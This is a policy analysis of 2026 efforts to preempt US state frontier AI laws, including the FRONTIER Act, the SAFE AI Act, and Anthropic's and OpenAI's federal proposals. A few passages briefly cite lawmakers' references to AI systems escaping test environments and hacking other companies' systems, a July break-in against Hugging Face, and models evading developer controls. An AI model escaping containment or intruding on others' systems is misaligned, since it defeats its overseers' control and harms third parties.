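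The recommendations are not binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. If Congress adopted them, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair competition law, so that claim might stand even if Congress overrode SB 53.

### What the task force has done

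The Justice Department established the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026, but there is little public evidence of its work. On 24 April the department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the state violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Its announcement does not mention the task force. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether the case was part of the task force's work.

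Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. The legislature replaced the law in May. The lawsuit may have hurried lawmakers, but the timing alone does not establish that.

In August the federal government also filed a statement in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The statement compared that law with federal ones, according to *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge refused to suspend the law, which had passed with one vote against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

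Neither case concerns catastrophic risk, and the equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. Andreessen Horowitz argued instead in September 2025 that bills like the RAISE Act burden trade between states without making people much safer. Courts sometimes strike down state laws for obstructing interstate commerce, but Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, doubts that they would do so here. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that state laws burdening interstate commerce generally stand unless they deliberately favor local businesses. An older test, from a 1970 case, weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits. To strike down the RAISE Act under that test, a judge would have to overrule New York's legislature on whether the act improves safety. A First Amendment challenge to compulsory disclosure would avoid this problem.

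The funding threat has also stalled. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the broadband notice and by late September had still not told states how they could use up to $21 billion, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). As of spring, the department had also not published its list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block. The FCC's deadline to start work on a disclosure standard is counted from the date that list is published.

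The FTC acted only after Colorado had repealed its law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In July it proposed to warn companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. An AI task force that the Justice Department announced in November has a different job, coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

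### The arguments for and against one national rule

Trump argued in his order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. This is a serious complaint about state AI law as a whole. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures S&P cites. A small company selling hiring software in every state could spend a lot on lawyers.

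The complaint is much weaker for frontier laws, because the three enacted laws are similar and their main duties fall only on large companies. These companies may not need 50 compliance programs anyway. Bryan McGowan of KPMG told S&P that most large companies build one program around international standards, though KPMG sells advice on such programs.

Evans and Langworthy's objection to a "de facto national regulator" fits frontier laws better. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for New York, so New York's rules can affect customers everywhere. But this objection is in tension with the complaint about conflicting rules, because the more closely states copy one another, the less their rules conflict and the more influence the first state has over the whole country.

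Supporters of preemption also argue that burdensome rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the contest as an "AI Cold War". The strength of this argument depends on how much a given law slows companies down. Bullock considers SB 53 a light burden because frontier developers already write and publish the safety documents it requires. A ban on releasing certain models, like the one removed from the RAISE Act, could delay a company far more.

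States reply that Congress has left them to deal with the danger alone. The March recommendations would do little to change that. They advise against any new federal body to regulate AI, and on frontier risks they call only for national security agencies to understand the models, plan for possible problems and consult developers. They do not propose that companies publish safety frameworks or report incidents. CSIS argues that state experiments should inform a federal law instead of being "seen as an impediment" to one. That argument becomes less persuasive once states stop trying different approaches and settle on nearly the same text.

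### Election money

The industry's political spending is more directly linked to frontier bills. Leading the Future, the industry's $100 million political network, made the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the network's backers, had fought SB 1047 in 2024, before it made its constitutional argument against the RAISE Act. At least this one firm went from opposing SB 1047 to funding a national campaign.

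But Bores was also running for Congress, which made him a convenient target for a network that wanted friendlier lawmakers in Washington. News of the network appeared in August 2025, weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium and before any frontier bill became law. Its backers may have mainly wanted to elect a Congress that would override state AI laws, and may have used Bores as a warning to other candidates. Supporters of regulation also raised political money, as Bores did for Governor Hochul.

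### Did the threat deter states?

Bullock expected the threat to broadband money to have the most effect on state legislation. He quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium fight that small conservative states needed the money, while California and New York could "afford to take a pass". The 2026 results fit that forecast. Frontier bills failed in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, while Illinois enacted one and New York completed its rewrite.

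Money may not be the reason, though. The Commerce Department did not announce its conditions while those three bills were pending, and White House officials lobbied the legislatures directly. Republican lawmakers also had more to lose from a quarrel with Trump than Democrats did. In September, Illinois and California were still waiting for final broadband agreements that almost every other state had signed, but Roll Call does not connect the delay to their AI laws.

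Nebraska's sponsor had defended her bill by citing the order's exception for child safety. That exception came after pressure from Republican states such as Florida, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). It protected states less than it seemed to, because it covered only the proposal for Congress and not lawsuits or funding.

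The threat of preemption also gave states a reason to copy one another. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in July 2025 that very different state laws could create the patchwork the moratorium's supporters feared, while similar ones could prepare the way for a shared standard. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, on terms that brought it close to SB 53. But the California, New York and Michigan bills had already converged on transparency by July, and the industry had also asked New York to match California. The federal threat probably strengthened the states' existing tendency to adopt similar bills.

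### Would the campaign have happened anyway?

The timing of the moratorium suggests that it would, but several kinds of evidence could make the answer firmer:

- Drafts and emails from the congressional staff who wrote the moratorium. If they discussed Colorado and the number of state bills but not SB 1047, the frontier bills were probably a minor cause.
- Lobbying records from before February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047. A request from that period to override state AI laws could not have been a reaction to the introduced bill.
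- A comparison with data privacy. If the same companies and trade groups sought a federal override of state privacy laws using the same arguments, they probably would have done so for AI as well.

Colorado's repeal is a partial test of the main rival explanation. It removed the law that federal officials had criticized most, yet two months later House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Colorado's law therefore can't be the only reason preemption is still on Congress's agenda.

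## Which state provisions reached proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but members had written half a dozen proposals since June. The House texts from June and July take many of their definitions and duties from California's SB 53. The proposals differ most over what should happen to SB 53. In June the sponsors wanted to freeze state rules on AI development for three years, but by December three bills would have let states keep stronger rules than the federal ones.

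### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, briefly announces a plan to build federal law on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, annotates the plan itself. In the plan, OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which the states work out the rules and Congress adopts them for the whole country, then overrides state laws on the same risks.

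States had already proposed or enacted most of the duties OpenAI listed. Companies would publish safety frameworks, hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". This reporting duty is narrower than California's, which also covers unreleased models. OpenAI itself asked California in August to regulate models before release.

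The main addition was a compulsory test of the most capable models before their public release, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it had 60 days to test a new model from Alder, the invented large developer, and had too few staff to finish in time, Alder could release the model without penalty.

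Khan worried most that the country could lose working state laws before the federal system was ready. Congress can override state laws in one sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop some of its tests, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. OpenAI did say that the override should come with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", but Congress could enact a framework long before an agency has the staff to run it.

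OpenAI also wrote that the three laws showed "a meaningful consensus". They have a lot in common, but this is partly because New York and Illinois copied California. They also differ in that only Illinois requires audits. Governor Pritzker had not yet signed the Illinois bill when OpenAI published the plan.

### The June draft and its three-year freeze

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the same threshold as in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk also used California's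 figures. Violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day.

For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while states could still have regulated how people used them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call found nothing in the draft that distinguished this from preemption. Beyond catastrophic risk, the draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks.

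This was a much smaller override than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had rejected in 2025, but it still caused trouble for Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had defended the stricter version of New York's bill, ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, and the group's president, Brad Carson, said the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups as well.

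In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists two more sponsors from each party.

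The U.S. House text of the bill has three tiers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the federal government. A company would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The top tier, which adds a licensed outside verifier, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

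These tests would include some companies that SB 53 treats lightly and let others go:

- A startup that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI would owe a safety framework under the federal bill, but not in California.
- A retailer that earns $20 billion a year and spends $300 million on AI over three years, mostly on one very large model, would owe a framework in California but not under the federal bill.
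- A startup that has spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not owe one under either.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If smaller models proved as dangerous as Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The Under Secretary would also have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. SB 53 sets no minimum beyond its list of topics, although New York Senator Gounardes had proposed state standards two months earlier. The federal bill does not specify whether its requirements would set a level of safety or only list the topics a framework must cover.

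The federal bill's registration clause closely follows the rewritten RAISE Act, the New York law that the bill would override. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement that names the developer's main owners. The federal penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

### What it would leave to the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would override state law on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for children, and rules for states' own use of AI. Rep. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315. The override would cover fewer subjects than the June freeze but might last longer, because the section doesn't mention an end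 date.

Judging by that summary, the section would override SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information. But a state could arguably still pass SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because neither is a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. Companies would challenge such a law in court.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or ask for a court order to make a company comply. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. California's attorney general would gain the power to seek court orders, which SB 1047 included but SB 53 does not.

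The narrower override largely satisfied Bullock. According to a press release archived by Capitol Releases, the sponsors had reworked the bill to narrow its preemption. In the release, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but noted that it still had flaws. His two judgments, weeks apart, suggest that he had objected mainly to the bill's treatment of state law.

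In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Trahan's office had listed whistleblower standards among the benefits of the June draft. Whistleblower protection, one of the few protections carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53, had therefore reached Congress and been dropped by July.

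### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democratic senator, were negotiating a separate bill. Stan, citing Reuters, reported that it would apply to the most advanced models and that the American companies with such models were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill would include the duty of care and the power to block releases. It would also override state AI laws, but how many is uncertain because no text has been published. The senators still disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

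Neither chamber was moving quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that met SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage. Politico noted the resemblance to the California law, but the draft covers fewer kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

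The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that, after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. That seems inconsistent with Khan's description of the framework, in which the government could block or reverse any release that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A rule limited to imminent catastrophes would give officials much less power.

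Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also depends on an imminent risk, so the two bills differ partly in whether a cabinet secretary or a court decides.

This part of the draft also resembles an amendment to SB 1047 that Anthropic requested from California in July 2024, which would have made an imminent risk of catastrophe one of the few grounds on which the state could act before any harm had occurred. The resemblance does not prove much, because the word "imminent" is common in emergency laws and lawmakers use it in different ways. But Anthropic's earlier request explains this part of the draft at least as well as any state law does.

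### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, two House proposals changed their approach to state law. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

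Targeted News Service reported that the full discussion draft followed on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared these two with the revised FRONTIER Act and found that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

The bills are otherwise quite different. Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's rules would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so stronger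 state laws would matter most if Congress chose that bill.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. If it had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI for the break-in without having to find a state law that covered it.

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections on 3 November and take over in January. The new approach to state law appeared sixteen days after the elections, and the Democratic victory probably made it easier. Trahan had needed Republican partners in July, and preemption was a Republican priority. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of her revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

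The election can't be the whole explanation. Trahan had been under pressure over preemption since June and had already narrowed it in July. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, whose own frontier bill the White House had opposed in February. She said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support suggests that some Republicans had their own reasons to protect state law. The sponsors had probably also done much of the work on their outline before anyone knew the election result.

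A Democratic Congress would not be enough to enact any of these bills, because President Trump wants a single national standard and could veto a bill that lets states go further. This year's bills, including the FRONTIER Act, will also lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who it would cover | Main requirements | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
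| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Frontier developers; yearly audits for large ones | Safety frameworks, audits and government tests that could not block a release | Override laws on the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety frameworks for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection | Override laws on AI development for three years |
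| FRONTIER Act, July | All frontier developers, with two higher tiers | Incident reports for all; frameworks and audits in the higher tiers | Override laws on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care; government could block releases | Override, with no published wording |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators; blocks only for imminent catastrophic risk | Override some laws |
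| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Frontier developers | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Keep stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline and December draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators, federal safety standards and liability | Keep stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act, December | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release | Keep stronger laws |

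### Where four provisions came from

A provision that reaches Congress from a state law may have started elsewhere. The table gives the earliest source for four of the most important provisions and, where known, the source of their wording.

| Provision | Federal proposals that use it | Earliest source | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | FRONTIER Act | President Biden's 2023 executive order | Elsewhere |
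| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | June draft, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft | SB 53, for this pair of figures | An enacted state law |
| Published safety framework | June draft, FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act | METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy, both from 2023 | Elsewhere, with wording from an enacted state law |
| Duty of care for catastrophic risk | Senate draft | Negligence law; SB 1047 was the first of the state frontier bills to use it | Possibly a failed bill |

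Biden's order used a computing threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the same threshold about three months later. Members of Congress could easily have taken the number from the order even if California had never written a bill.

The FRONTIER Act does take the definitions that accompany its computing threshold from California's SB 53. It defines a foundation model with the same three tests and counts computing from later training in the same way.

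The federal texts set their harm threshold at the same number of deaths and dollar amount of damage as the final version of SB 53. SB 1047, the June 2025 RAISE Act and earlier drafts of SB 53 had set different figures. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, had already defined catastrophe by deaths and dollars, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example.

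The FRONTIER Act also copies smaller details of California's definition. Both definitions list "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit without human oversight, and both exclude lawful activity by the federal government. That exclusion probably comes from Anthropic's request about military and intelligence work. California refused the request for SB 1047, which failed, but granted it in SB 53, which became law.

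The federal FRONTIER Act would widen the definition in SB 53, which covers "expert-level" help with certain weapons. The federal bill covers any help that is not publicly available and adds cyber weapons to the list.

METR and Anthropic had the idea of a safety framework before any of these bills existed, and SB 1047 would have made it a legal duty. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework". SB 53 uses the same phrase and the same name for the document, while SB 1047 does not. This is strong evidence that the House drafters worked from SB 53, the enacted law. It does not rule out an earlier influence from SB 1047, since Wiener wrote both California bills.

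The **duty of care** is the only one of the four provisions that no state has enacted for catastrophic risk. Among frontier AI bills, it appeared only in SB 1047 and, in a similar form, in the RAISE Act before its rewrite.

But senators could have proposed a duty of care without such an example. Duties of care are long established in American civil law, and in 2024 the Senate passed a children's safety bill that included one for online platforms. The new draft reportedly aims to make companies design products that prevent certain harms, which resembles that bill as much as it resembles SB 1047. Published text would help show which was the source. California would be the likelier one if the draft let courts compare a developer's safety framework with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have.

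### Whether anyone credits SB 1047

The people behind these proposals publicly credit recent events or SB 1047's successors, but not the bill itself. Obernolte and Trahan's June article in Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opens with Trump's new order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of its Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Jacobs also cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

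The FRONTIER Act's summary does not mention SB 1047, but it names only state laws that the bill is meant to override. SB 1047 never became law, so it would not belong on that list even if the drafters had learned a lot from it.

OpenAI's blueprint is a better test because it lists the laws the company wanted Congress to build on, which were SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The list leaves out SB 1047, but the blueprint also recommends that large developers "annually retain an independent third party to audit compliance", which is close to the audit clause that the Illinois bill had kept from SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but less than two years after the veto it recommended nearly the same wording to Congress as part of a consensus among the states.
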